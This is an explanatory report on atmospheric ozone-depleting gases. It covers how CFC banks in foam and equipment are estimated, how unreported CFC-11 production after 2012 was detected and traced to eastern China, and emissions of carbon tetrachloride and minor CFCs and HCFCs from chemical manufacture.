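Production falls to zero in year 3, but emissions fall by only 15 per cent. If nobody destroyed any gas, leakage would halve in about 23 years, or in less than seven at a leak rate of 10 per cent a year.

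Once production has stopped, emissions from the bank can rise only if a larger share of it leaks each year, for example because builders demolish many old buildings at once. This is one reason the bank was a poor explanation for the rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012.

### How fast the gas escapes

In the 1970s most CFCs went into spray cans, solvents and other uses that released them almost immediately. As manufacturers gave up those uses, a growing share went into refrigerators, air conditioners and insulation, which are meant to hold the gas. According to Lickley and colleagues, up to 90 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 made in the 1990s entered the bank, the stock of gas held in such products.

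Rigid foam for appliances loses about 4 per cent of its gas during manufacture, and foam sprayed onto a surface loses about 25 per cent, according to Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*. Shredding foam for disposal also releases gas, and soil might break down some of this gas if the foam were carefully buried instead.

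Cooling equipment, which holds most of the remaining CFC-12, loses its CFCs sooner than foam does. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) estimated that leakage from the CFC-12 bank fell by 54 per cent between 2002–2012 and 2014–2016, compared with only 18 per cent for the CFC-11 bank.

The example's leak rate of 3 per cent a year is realistic for CFC-11. In the 2020 paper's projection, the bank releases about 1,320 kt between 2020 and 2100, including about 32 kt in 2030. A bank of 1,450 kt leaking at that rate would produce both figures. The true rate is unlikely to stay constant, though, because the leakiest products empty first.

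### Subtracting emissions from production

The simplest way to estimate the size of a bank is to add up all the gas that factories have reported making and subtract the amount that has reached the air, as calculated from atmospheric concentrations. Before 2006, the treaty's scientific assessments relied on this method. It requires no information about foam or refrigerators, but the result is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can cause a large error in the estimate. The next table shows this problem with round figures.

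| Assumption | Made to date (kt) | Emitted to date (kt) | Bank (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Production was 5% higher | 10,500 | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Emissions were 5% higher | 10,000 | 9,450 | 550 |

The real figures for CFC-11 are about as sensitive. Lickley and colleagues found that raising production by 5 per cent made the calculated 2011 bank about 50 per cent larger, and raising it by 10 per cent doubled the bank.

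The assumed lifetime matters even more, because it changes the calculated emissions for every year. With a constant lifetime of 45 years, the CFC-11 bank would have been empty by 2010, whereas with lifetimes from atmospheric models, which averaged 62.9 years over the period, it still held almost 1,000 kt. The modelled lifetimes were longest in the early decades because CFC-11 was then building up quickly near the ground, and much of it had not yet reached the altitudes where sunlight destroys it.

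### Counting foam and equipment

Analysts can instead calculate the bank by tallying sales of each gas by use, estimating how long each type of product lasts and how fast it leaks, and adding up what should be left. The result does not depend on the gas's atmospheric lifetime, but it does depend on complete sales records and on leak rates that may come from a few products and not apply everywhere.

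In 2005 TEAP and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published counts of the bank that were much larger than the scientific assessments' figures. TEAP suggested a year later that longer atmospheric lifetimes could explain part of the difference, and later modelling supported this. The assessments then switched to a hybrid method, which started from the counted bank for 2008 and updated it each year with reported production and calculated emissions. This kept errors from earlier decades out of the sum, though new errors have accumulated since 2008.

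### Estimating everything together

Lickley and colleagues combined the two approaches with Bayesian statistics, which scientists also use to trace emissions to regions. The 2021 version works roughly as follows:

1. A computer picks a possible history of production, leak rates, losses during manufacture and atmospheric lifetimes. It draws each from a range based on industry data or atmospheric models.
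2. It runs the bank equation (without a term for destruction) from 1955 onwards, and calculates the emissions and concentrations that would have resulted.
3. It repeats this a million times.
4. It gives more weight to the histories that come closest to the concentrations measured between 1980 and 2010.

The most heavily weighted histories show which combinations of banks, leak rates and lifetimes best fit the evidence. In the 2020 version, the team fixed the lifetimes before each run, but in 2021 it estimated them too, jointly for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113. Sunlight destroys all three gases in the same part of the atmosphere, so a model that gives a short lifetime for one usually gives short lifetimes for the others.

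According to the 2020 paper, total CFC-11 production between 1955 and 2016 was probably 13 per cent larger than the figures in earlier assessments based on the reports, with an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points. In the round numbers above, an extra 13 per cent would be 1,300 kt, more than the starting bank.

This is weaker evidence of under-reporting than it looks. The team assumed that true production could be well above the reported amount but no more than 5 per cent below it, so the calculation could hardly have found much over-reporting. Under-reporting also does not necessarily mean cheating. Most of the pre-1989 figures come from an industry survey, and any CFC-11 that the survey missed was legal because the treaty had not yet taken effect.

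### The estimates for CFC-11 and CFC-12

Chipperfield and colleagues give two estimates of the CFC-11 bank in 2018, one from counting and one from combining both kinds of evidence. Neither includes unreported production after 2010.

| Gas | Method | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Production minus emissions, 45-year lifetime | Empty by 2010 |
| CFC-11 | Production minus emissions, modelled lifetimes | Almost 1,000 kt in 2010 |
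| CFC-11 | Counting | Up to 1,475 kt in 2018 |
| CFC-11 | Both kinds of evidence | 900 to 2,300 kt in 2018 |
| CFC-12 | Counted bank for 2008, updated each year (2018 assessment) | Already empty |
| CFC-12 | Bayesian, 2020 version | About 290 kt still to escape after 2020 |

The estimate of an empty CFC-11 bank is the least believable of these, since many buildings and appliances from before the phase-out are still standing or running. Sales records and atmospheric data also both support the higher estimates, but the Bayesian results are only partly independent of the counts because the team took its leak rates from the same inventories.

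TEAP and the scientific panel are both updating their work on banks and their emissions. TEAP's progress report (2026) covers the management of refrigerants over their whole life and the worldwide distribution of halon banks, which fire-protection firms now depend on for supplies. The scientific panel's full 2026 assessment will include a chapter of updates on ozone-depleting substances, according to NOAA.

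### How the bank changes the emission gap

An auditor calculates expected emissions by multiplying the size of the bank by its leak rate. The world emitted about 52 kt of CFC-11 in 2019, based on Chipperfield and colleagues' figures of 70 kt for 2018 and a fall of 18 kt the following year. The next table subtracts leakage from that total, using three of the bank sizes above and three assumed leak rates.

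| Bank | Gap if 1% leaks | Gap if 2% leaks | Gap if 3% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 kt | 43 kt | 34 kt | 25 kt |
| 1,475 kt | 37 kt | 23 kt | 8 kt |
| 2,300 kt | 29 kt | 6 kt | −17 kt |

A negative gap means that the bank can't have been both that large and that leaky. Measurements can rule out such combinations, but they can't easily distinguish a large bank that leaks slowly from a small one that leaks fast. Chipperfield and colleagues put the excess for 2019 at 1 to 50 kt, so almost all of the CFC-11 emitted that year could have been lawful, or almost none of it.

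Researchers can estimate excess emissions without knowing the size of the bank by extending the trend in emissions from before the rise. Chipperfield and colleagues did this with a straight line through 2002–2012 and found a total excess of 120 kt by 2019. They treat this as a lower limit because the method counts any unreported emissions already occurring before 2012 as normal. Subtracting expected bank emissions instead gives as much as 440 kt.

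The 2021 Bayesian estimates divide emissions for 2014–2016 as follows, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets. (Each figure is the middle of its own range, so the rows do not add up exactly.)

| Gas | Total (kt a year) | From the bank | Not from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 77.6 | 54.4 | 23.2 (13.7 to 35.8) |
| CFC-12 | 59.3 | 42.7 | 18.3 (−2.3 to 36.8) |
| CFC-113 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 7.8 (4.6 to 10.4) |

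The CFC-11 gap is about twice as large as the rise in total emissions, which was 10.9 kt a year between 2002–2012 and 2014–2016. Leakage from the bank should have fallen by about 12 kt over the same period, so other sources had to offset that fall as well as account for the rise. Total CFC-12 emissions fell, as they would under compliance, but estimated leakage fell faster, which left a gap.

That CFC-12 gap is much less certain. In their 2020 paper, Lickley and colleagues found that the bank could account for CFC-12 emissions without any unexpected source. The main change was in the atmospheric lifetime, which the 2021 analysis put at 84.7 years, compared with the recommended 102. With roughly 520 ppt of CFC-12 in the air, the shorter lifetime alone adds about 22 kt a year to calculated emissions, more than the whole gap.

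The shorter lifetime could still be right. The recommended value depends partly on earlier studies that calculated lifetimes from assumed emissions, which Lickley and colleagues think were too low. When they treated each gas separately, they also estimated a short CFC-12 lifetime, but a longer CFC-11 lifetime and a larger CFC-11 bank. However, they held leak rates constant after 2010, and their range for the CFC-12 gap includes zero.

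Chipperfield and colleagues report that global CFC-12 emissions fell by 38 ± 15 per cent between 2018 and 2019, when CFC-11 emissions also dropped. A bank leaking at a steady rate could not produce such a fall, which suggests that some of the earlier CFC-12 came from another source. Unusual winds may have exaggerated the fall, however, as they can in any single year. The scientific panel's 2022 assessment, on NOAA's website, also cites regional data suggesting that some CFC-12 emissions may have been linked to the unreported production of CFC-11. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the decline as evidence of a successful phase-out there.

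### National bank inventories

Better counts would narrow the range of expected emissions, and governments need them to decide what to collect and destroy. Lickley and colleagues estimated that if all the CFCs in banks in 2020 escaped by 2100, they would warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. Nobody could recover all of this gas, and removing foam that still insulates a building could waste enough energy to outweigh the benefit.

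The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 developing countries compile national inventories of banks and draw up plans for collecting, transporting and disposing of the gas, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The inventories cover used or unwanted substances, such as refrigerant recovered from scrapped equipment. They are useful for planning destruction plants, but may leave out the foam still in walls, which holds most of the world's remaining CFC-11. Auditors will also need to know how fast that foam leaks, and they can't work that out from a list of stored cylinders.

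## How unreported CFC-11 production was found

Governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so their reports did not show that large amounts were being made after the 2010 phase-out. Scientists noticed the problem in measurements of clean air, used pollution plumes to trace much of it to eastern China, and later saw emissions fall again. The case is the best test so far of how global totals, regional inversions and bank estimates work together when the reported figures are wrong.

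### The slowdown after 2012

Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 ± 0.3 ppt a year. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2 ppt a year, and all three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the change. Stephen Montzka, the NOAA scientist who led the work, had discussed the slowdown at two conferences in 2016, in talks whose titles left open whether winds or slower breakdown of the gas could be the cause. *Nature* received the team's paper in November 2017 and published it in May 2018.

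In that paper, Montzka and colleagues calculated that average CFC-11 emissions rose from 54 ± 3 kt a year in 2002–2012 to 67 ± 3 kt in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 kt, or about 25 per cent. They assumed an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, and the usual figure of 52 years would make both levels higher. This was the first sustained rise in emissions of any of the three most abundant CFCs since production controls began in the late 1980s. The concentration of CFC-11 fell throughout, so EIA's *Major Climate Win* (2021) is wrong to describe the 25 per cent as an increase in concentration.

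The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had also widened by about 50 per cent, to a size last seen almost two decades earlier, which pointed to a source in the north. The team found more specific evidence at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where autumn winds bring some air from Asia. The air samples NOAA collects there each week contain traces of Asian pollution, including HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane. Every autumn since 2009, these two gases had tended to rise and fall together across the samples, but CFC-11 began to vary with them only after 2012. The team traced the air's path backwards and found that the most polluted samples had been more exposed to emissions from eastern Asia than the cleaner ones. Weaker destruction in the stratosphere would not make CFC-11 rise and fall with industrial pollution from one region.

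### Ruling out winds, old foam and accidents

The team's simulations had shown that changes in the winds could account for up to half of the calculated rise. Old foam and equipment were harder to rule out as a source, because nobody knows exactly how much CFC-11 they hold. The team started from an estimate that this bank held 1,420 kt in 2008, when emissions of 54 kt a year were 3.8 per cent of it. If emissions had stayed at 54 kt a year and nobody had added new gas, about 1,100 kt would have remained by 2014. Releasing 67 kt a year from this smaller bank would mean a leak rate of 6.1 per cent.

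If the bank was larger, a smaller rise in the leak rate would explain the emissions. But even if the 2008 bank was twice as large as estimated, the leak rate would have had to rise from 1.9 to 2.7 per cent, an increase of 40 per cent in about six years. There is no obvious reason why foam sealed inside walls would start leaking that much faster all over the world at once.

Most CFC-11 used in the 1970s went into buildings and products in rich countries, so an increase caused by demolishing more old buildings should have appeared there first. Measurements over the United States instead showed emissions declining from 2008 to 2014. The team also considered CFC-11 that plants might make accidentally while producing HCFC-22 and similar chemicals, but it expected the amounts to be fairly small and plants to capture most or all of the gas and recycle or destroy it.

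The remaining explanation was new, unreported production. The team reached this conclusion by elimination, so it would fail if they had overlooked another source, and in 2018 they could not identify a factory, product or country responsible. The Mauna Loa samples suggested that the gas came from eastern Asia, but Hawaii is too far away to map the sources accurately.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

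The stations at Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan, were much closer. At both, the CFC-11 spikes that accompany passing pollution grew larger after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019).

Rigby and colleagues combined these readings with weather models and calculated that CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China roughly doubled, from about 6.4 kt a year in 2008–2012 to 13.4 kt a year in 2014–2017, an increase of 7.0 ± 3.0 kt a year. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Rigby told the science magazine Eos that the team could not yet say whether the gas came from one place or several.

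The team also checked the other regions where stations could detect a change. It found no significant increase elsewhere in eastern Asia, and readings from stations outside Asia were consistent with falling regional emissions.

Rigby and colleagues concluded that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Science News gives the global rise as 11 to 17 kt a year, so 4 to 10 kt a year had no known location. Some of that could also have come from China, because the area that the two stations cover well has only about 35 per cent of the country's population. The rest could have come from countries with no suitable station nearby, or the global estimate could have been too high.

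New production was also the most likely explanation for the regional rise. Rigby thought the increase was too large to come from demolishing old buildings. But the plume readings could not show which industry was responsible.

### What investigators and inspectors found

Investigators and reporters had already supplied much of that answer. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) sent investigators to China immediately after the 2018 paper came out. They found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam makers, according to EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Reporters from The New York Times also found evidence that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11.

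EIA says that the foam industry is concentrated in the areas Rigby's team later identified. This agreement is good evidence because EIA investigated the year before the regional map appeared, so its investigators could not have used the map to choose where to look. However, the foam makers mostly bought CFC-11 rather than producing it. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the ground investigations with finding widespread illegal production, whereas EIA's statement describes widespread use. Drums of CFC-11 at a foam factory show that someone supplied the gas, but not how much that supplier made or where.

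In August 2018 Zeng Rong, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Britain, wrote to the Guardian that China would "continue cracking down on illegal production and use" of ozone-depleting substances. Chinese officials inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and told meetings of the protocol's parties in both years that they had found some banned substances. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, they also reported arrests, seizures of materials and the demolition of production facilities.

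Officials reported finding very little CFC-11 compared with what the air measurements implied. One reason may be that inspectors see only what is on a site on the day they visit, while atmospheric estimates cover a whole year. The extra 7 kt a year from eastern China is about 19 tonnes a day. A workshop that made CFC-11 to order and shipped it within days would have had little in stock when inspectors arrived, and after the publicity of mid-2018 its owners would have had good reason to remove any that remained. Officials may also have missed the larger plants or reported only part of what they found. No public account of the inspections comes close to explaining where 7 kt a year came from.

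### The fall in 2019

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) reported in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 kt between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10 kt, slightly below the 2008–2012 average of 56 kt. They used measurements from both NOAA and AGAGE and corrected them for unusual winds. By the end of 2019 the concentration was falling by 1.0 per cent a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. By then, emissions were replacing a little under half of the gas that broke down, compared with about three-quarters in 2016.

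The other signs that had accompanied the rise also reversed. The difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres returned to its earlier size by the end of 2019. In the autumn of 2019, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer varied with other pollutants from Asia. Those pollutants still varied together, and the samples were about as sensitive to emissions from eastern Asia as before, so a change in the winds could not easily explain this. The pandemic could not explain it either, because emissions had fallen before the economic slowdown began in late January 2020.

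NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) covers this study and a second one, on eastern China, whose first author was Sunyoung Park. Chipperfield and colleagues delayed their report for the parties so that they could include both papers. They estimate that eastern China's emissions fell by 10 ± 3 kt between 2014–2017 and 2019, after an earlier increase of 7 ± 4 kt. Emissions in 2019 were therefore probably 2 or 3 kt below their level before the increase.

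Both globally and in eastern China, the fall in emissions was larger relative to the uncertainty than the rise was. The fall also makes the rise more believable, because illegal factories can start up and shut down within months, whereas old foam would not suddenly leak faster in 2013 and then slow down again six years later.

### Evidence from related chemicals

The process that turns carbon tetrachloride into CFC-11 usually makes some CFC-12 as well, so a hidden CFC-11 industry should leak all three gases.

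In eastern China, carbon tetrachloride emissions apparently rose from 6.0 ± 1.4 kt a year in 2011–2012 to 10 ± 2 kt in 2014–2017, then returned to about the earlier level between 2017 and 2019, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. CFC-12 emissions there dropped suddenly in about 2016. Old CFC-11 foam could not have produced this pattern because it contains no carbon tetrachloride.

Neither gas is a perfect marker, because old cooling equipment also leaks CFC-12 and several other parts of the chemical industry emit carbon tetrachloride. Global emissions of carbon tetrachloride did not track those of CFC-11 after 2012, although data from the two networks show different year-to-year changes. The regional data still strengthen the case considerably, because three gases from one manufacturing chain rose above expected levels in the same region and then fell.

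Carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 declined before CFC-11 did, which makes sense if production slowed first. Those two gases escape while a plant is running, whereas much of the CFC-11 escapes later, when workers blow the foam. Montzka and colleagues cite industry estimates that 4 to 10 per cent of the CFC-11 is lost during production and another 17 to 50 per cent during foam-blowing. Foam makers with stored drums of CFC-11 could have kept emitting it for some time after their suppliers cut back.

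### How much each contributed

The order of events matters for deciding who stopped the emissions.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Global CFC-11 emissions begin to rise |
| About 2016 | CFC-12 emissions from eastern China drop suddenly |
| About 2017 | Carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China begin to fall |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues publish evidence of the global rise |
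| Mid-2018 | EIA investigates foam makers, and the difference between the hemispheres starts to narrow |
| Late 2018 and 2019 | Chinese officials inspect factories |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China |
| 2019 | Global CFC-11 emissions fall by about a quarter |

The discovery came almost entirely from atmospheric measurements. Reported production was near zero, and no government or campaign group had raised an alarm before the 2018 paper. Rigby told Eos that without the atmospheric records "we would have no idea that new production was occurring". Detection was slow, though, as emissions had been rising for about five years when the paper appeared.

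The ground investigators identified the industry that was using the gas, which the scientists could not do. EIA had evidence from the foam trade within months, while the regional study took another year. Chinese inspections had already begun by the time that study was published, so it confirmed the location of a problem that officials were already dealing with.

It is harder to say how much of the fall came from enforcement. Only the Chinese authorities could raid and demolish plants in China, and the sharpest drop in emissions coincided with their campaign. Montzka and colleagues think the drop probably resulted from stronger enforcement after 2017 in China and elsewhere. But if carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 are reliable indicators of CFC-11 production, production in eastern China was already shrinking before May 2018, and publicity about the global rise could not have caused that. Earlier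 local enforcement, weaker demand or a change in the price of legal alternatives might have caused it. The inspections probably helped end production that was already declining, and made it riskier to start again.

The scientists' publicity may have led some illegal producers to shut down before any inspector arrived. In 2019 Neil Harris, an atmospheric chemist at Cranfield University who did not work on the regional study, told Eos that attention from scientists and the media would be enough to make the Chinese government regulate its factories. Some illegal producers presumably expected this in 2018. The atmospheric data do not show whether police closed a plant or its owner shut it down out of fear.

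### The emissions nobody located

Chipperfield and colleagues attribute 60 ± 40 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, and 60 ± 30 per cent of the later fall. Subtracting the regional changes from the global ones leaves a very uncertain estimate for the rest of the world.

| Period | Global change (kt a year) | Eastern China (kt a year) | Remainder (kt a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | +13 ± 7 | +7 ± 4 | +6 ± 8 |
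| 2014–2017 to 2019 | −18 ± 6 | −10 ± 3 | −8 ± 7 |

(The last column assumes that errors in the global and regional estimates are independent.)

Montzka and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that other regions contributed to the fall. They may be right, but both remainders are close enough to zero that eastern China could have been the only important source. If there were other sources, their emissions rose and fell at roughly the same time as eastern China's. Factories elsewhere in China, too far from Gosan and Hateruma to be detected there, would fit that timing better than unrelated producers on another continent. So would foam makers abroad who bought Chinese CFC-11, since their emissions would have dropped when the supply did. No published measurement shows whether other sources contributed or which ones they were.

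Investigators also never publicly explained the full supply chain. Making CFC-11 on this scale takes thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, which someone must have produced illegally or diverted from legal uses.

Forecasters had expected the decline in CFC-11 to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 between 2002 and 2012 as the foam bank emptied. It did not, which could have meant that illegal production was already under way. After correcting for the winds, Montzka and colleagues found that emissions had fallen by about 2 per cent a year over that decade, much closer to what would be expected from a shrinking bank. Unusual conditions in the stratosphere between 2000 and 2006 had hidden part of the decline.

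### Emissions since the fall

The emission records in the panel's special report and the 2021 *Nature* paper both end in 2019, when emissions were 52 ± 10 kt. From the earlier trend in emissions and steady leak rates, Montzka and colleagues estimated that 2019 emissions were still 2 to 24 kt above what the old bank should have released. Even a 24 kt excess would not require continuing production, because foam made illegally between 2013 and 2018 will leak for decades. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that eastern China's bank held up to 112 kt of extra CFC-11.

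The early end to the episode limited the damage. Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that the unexpected emissions up to 2019 will delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. These figures exclude any illegally produced gas still in foam.

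## Carbon tetrachloride, minor CFCs and leaks from chemical manufacture

Foam makers in eastern China were using illegally produced CFC-11. Measured emissions of several other gases are also higher than expected, but much of the excess may come from chemical plants operating legally. The treaty exempts feedstock from its limits and does not cap how much of it may leak. In 1990 the parties urged one another to minimise such leaks. In 1992 they agreed, in Decision IV/12, that "insignificant quantities" emitted during manufacture do not count as controlled substances, but they did not set a threshold.

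### Carbon tetrachloride

Production of carbon tetrachloride for uses that release it to the air was supposed to end worldwide in 2010. Governments' reports implied that emissions should have been about 3 kt a year after that, and no more than 8 kt, but the concentration in the air was falling far too slowly for emissions to be that low.

The *SPARC Report on the Mystery of Carbon Tetrachloride* (Liang, Newman and Reimann, 2016), from an international research programme on the stratosphere, narrowed the gap from both sides. On the atmospheric side, it revised the lifetime. Sunlight destroys carbon tetrachloride in the stratosphere, but soils and the ocean also take some up, and newer evidence showed that they do so more slowly than scientists had thought. The estimated lifetime rose from 26 to 33 years. The next table shows the effect, using round figures for about 2014, when the concentration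 was roughly 82 ppt and falling by 1.2 ppt a year. (One ppt of carbon tetrachloride is about 27.2 kt.)

| Assumed lifetime | Yearly loss (kt) | Yearly change (kt) | Emissions (kt a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 86 | −33 | 53 |
| 33 years | 68 | −33 | 35 |

In *Current sources of carbon tetrachloride (CCl4) in our atmosphere*, Sherry, McCulloch and colleagues (2018) updated the estimate of industrial emissions, including sources missing from the reports. The largest source, at about 13 kt a year, was plants that make chloromethanes and perchloroethylene. These plants react chlorine with small carbon compounds, and some carbon tetrachloride forms even when it is not the intended product. Leaks during feedstock use added about 2 kt a year, and contaminated land and chlorine plants may have added up to 10 kt. The total was 15 to 25 kt a year.

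The gap therefore shrank from about 50 kt to between 10 and 20 kt, and uncertainty in the lifetime could explain much of what remains. With a lifetime of 40 years, for example, emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements would fall to 23 kt.

Analysts have since raised the assumed leak rate as well. Reimann and colleagues use 4.3 per cent of production, made up of 2 per cent lost while making carbon tetrachloride and 2.3 per cent lost while using it. But researchers proposed higher losses partly to close the gap, so a smaller gap is not independent evidence that the new rate is right.

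Even the higher leak rate doesn't explain all the emissions. Factories made almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out substances in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform accounted for 97 per cent of this. Subtracting the CFCs leaves about 399,000 tonnes. If all of that were carbon tetrachloride, a 4.3 per cent leak would release only about 17 kt. For 2022, Reimann and colleagues assign another 5 kt to by-product from the manufacture of PVC plastic and 21 kt to "legacy and unexplained emissions". They assume that these 21 kt will shrink by 5 per cent a year, which is hard to justify while the emissions remain unexplained.

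Regional measurements show that much of the carbon tetrachloride emitted comes from eastern Asia. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* (Lunt, Park and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the region emitted 16 kt a year between 2009 and 2016, with a range of 9 to 24 kt. Most came from eastern China, where emissions did not fall after the 2010 deadline. *Toward resolving the mysterious budget discrepancy of ozone-depleting carbon tetrachloride (CCl4)* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2018) put China's emissions at 23.6 ± 7.1 kt a year for 2011–2015.

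Some of the carbon tetrachloride emissions were probably illegal. Lunt and colleagues found signs of a new source in Shandong after 2012, the same province and period as the unreported CFC-11. But emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose by only about 4 kt a year during the CFC-11 episode, and they continued after it ended. Most of the remaining emissions could come from lawful chemical plants, which are also concentrated in that part of China.

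### Five minor CFCs

*Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* (Western, Vollmer and colleagues, 2023) examined five little-known CFCs. Emissions of all five rose during a decade when CFC production for ordinary uses was supposed to have ended. Weighted by the damage they do to ozone, their combined emissions increased from the equivalent of 1.6 ± 0.2 kt of CFC-11 in 2010 to 4.2 ± 0.4 kt in 2020.

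| Gas | Likely source |
|---|---|
| CFC-113a | Feedstock for HFC-134a and other chemicals |
| CFC-114a | Intermediate in making HFC-134a, and by-product of HFC-125 |
| CFC-115 | By-product of HFC-125 |
| CFC-13 | Uncertain |
| CFC-112a | Uncertain |

(The letter "a" marks an isomer, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. An intermediate is a chemical that forms partway through a process and that the plant should convert before it finishes.)

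The evidence for the first three is partly that known processes for making HFCs produce or consume them. Reimann and colleagues also consider the banks of CFC-113, CFC-114, CFC-115 and their isomers too small to matter, which leaves leaks from manufacture as the main legal explanation. Neither argument establishes how much any plant releases.

If CFC-115 comes from making HFC-125, its emissions should fall over the next decade as the Kigali Amendment cuts HFC production. If they keep rising, either there is another source or plants are leaking more per tonne of HFC-125. Reimann and colleagues estimate that CFC-115 escapes at about 0.8 per cent of the mass of HFC-125 produced. The CFC-115 these plants generate has no commercial use, so they could separate and destroy it.

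The five gases have done little harm to ozone so far. Their combined effect on ozone in 2020 was less than a tenth of that of the CFC-11 emitted in 2019. Their effect on climate was large for the tonnage emitted, equivalent to 47 ± 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### HCFC-123 and HCFC-124

HFC-125, an ingredient of many refrigerant blends, may be responsible for two more unexpected trends. More than 90 per cent of it comes from plants that react perchloroethylene with hydrogen fluoride in stages:

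perchloroethylene → HCFC-121 → HCFC-122 → HCFC-123 → HCFC-124 → HFC-125

Western, Bourguet and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of leakage during HFC-125 production on the increase in HCFC-123*, found that emissions of HCFC-123 and HCFC-124 are not falling, even though the parties are phasing out HCFCs. In AGAGE's data, emissions of HCFC-124 fell from 7.1 ± 1.1 kt in 2003 to 2.5 ± 0.8 kt in 2019, then rose to 3.3 ± 0.7 kt in 2023. NOAA's data show a smaller rise, from 2.4 ± 0.9 kt in 2018 to 2.8 ± 0.7 kt in 2023.

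Both increases are within the stated uncertainties. The researchers still think the increases are real, because the decline in concentration slowed in both networks and instruments measure concentrations more precisely than anyone can calculate emissions. If the atmosphere had started removing HCFC-124 more slowly, other gases removed by the same process would have shown it too.

To see whether HFC-125 plants could be the source, the team added leakage from these plants to a version of the Bayesian method that Lickley and colleagues had applied to CFC banks.

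| Source of HCFC-124 | 2005 (kt) | 2023 (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| HFC-125 manufacture | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Both together | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Calculated from AGAGE's measurements | 6.3 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 0.7 |

The best match requires HCFC-124 to leak at 1.0 ± 0.2 per cent of the mass of HFC-125 produced. The model included HFC-125 plants as the only unreported source, so any excess had to come from them. A leak of about 1 per cent would therefore be enough to explain the increase, but this does not establish that plants leak that much. TEAP had estimated only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for this process in 2023.

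The team also considered whether the HCFC-124 might be an impurity in HFC-125 that had already been sold. Leaks from air conditioners at several monitoring stations had given the researchers accidental samples of refrigerant, in which HCFC-124 made up at most 0.046 per cent of the HFC-125. Worldwide, that proportion would amount to about 50 tonnes of HCFC-124 a year, far too little to explain the emissions.

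Regional measurements neither confirm nor rule out the HFC-125 explanation. Emissions in eastern China are generally higher near known HFC-125 factories, but many other chemical plants are in the same areas. Eastern China's emissions have stayed at about 0.45 kt a year since 2015, so they can't explain a global rise that began around 2019. Emissions from western Europe and the United States have fallen to about 0.02 and 0.26 kt a year, respectively. Even if Japan, North Korea and South Korea each emit 0.1 kt, the study's upper limit, all these regions together account for only about a third of the 2023 total. The rest comes from places that the study's stations don't cover well, including other parts of China.

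Leaks from HFC-125 production are a weaker explanation for HCFC-123 emissions, which reached 5.0 ± 1.0 kt in 2023. To explain that amount, the leak would have to equal about 2 per cent of HFC-125 production, whereas TEAP estimated 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. HCFC-123 also forms a step earlier than HCFC-124, so less of it should escape. Western and colleagues conclude that there is probably another substantial source. Old air-conditioning chillers contain some HCFC-123, but nobody knows how much.

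### Where the 3.6 per cent leak rate comes from

The old assumption that feedstock losses were only 0.5 per cent of production comes from TEAP, which gave that figure in 1994 for well-designed, well-managed plants. Feedstock use also seemed likely at the time to become unimportant, because production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main use of carbon tetrachloride, was about to end. Instead, feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Reimann and colleagues, as manufacturers made more HFCs, fluorinated plastics and newer refrigerants. Plants and importers reported 1,947,949 tonnes for 2024, about half of it HCFC-22, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

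Reimann and colleagues cite two estimates of how much escapes. The first divides global emissions, calculated from air measurements, by the production that countries report, and gives 2 to 4 per cent for feedstocks other than carbon tetrachloride. The second adds up the losses at each stage:

| Stage | Share of production lost |
|---|---|
| Making the feedstock | 2.5% |
| Distributing it | 0.5% |
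| Converting it into the final product | 0.6% |
| Total | 3.6% |

At this rate, 36 tonnes escape for every 1,000 tonnes of feedstock produced, compared with 5 tonnes at the old rate. If this rate applied to all the feedstock reported for 2024, about 70 kt would have escaped instead of 10 kt.

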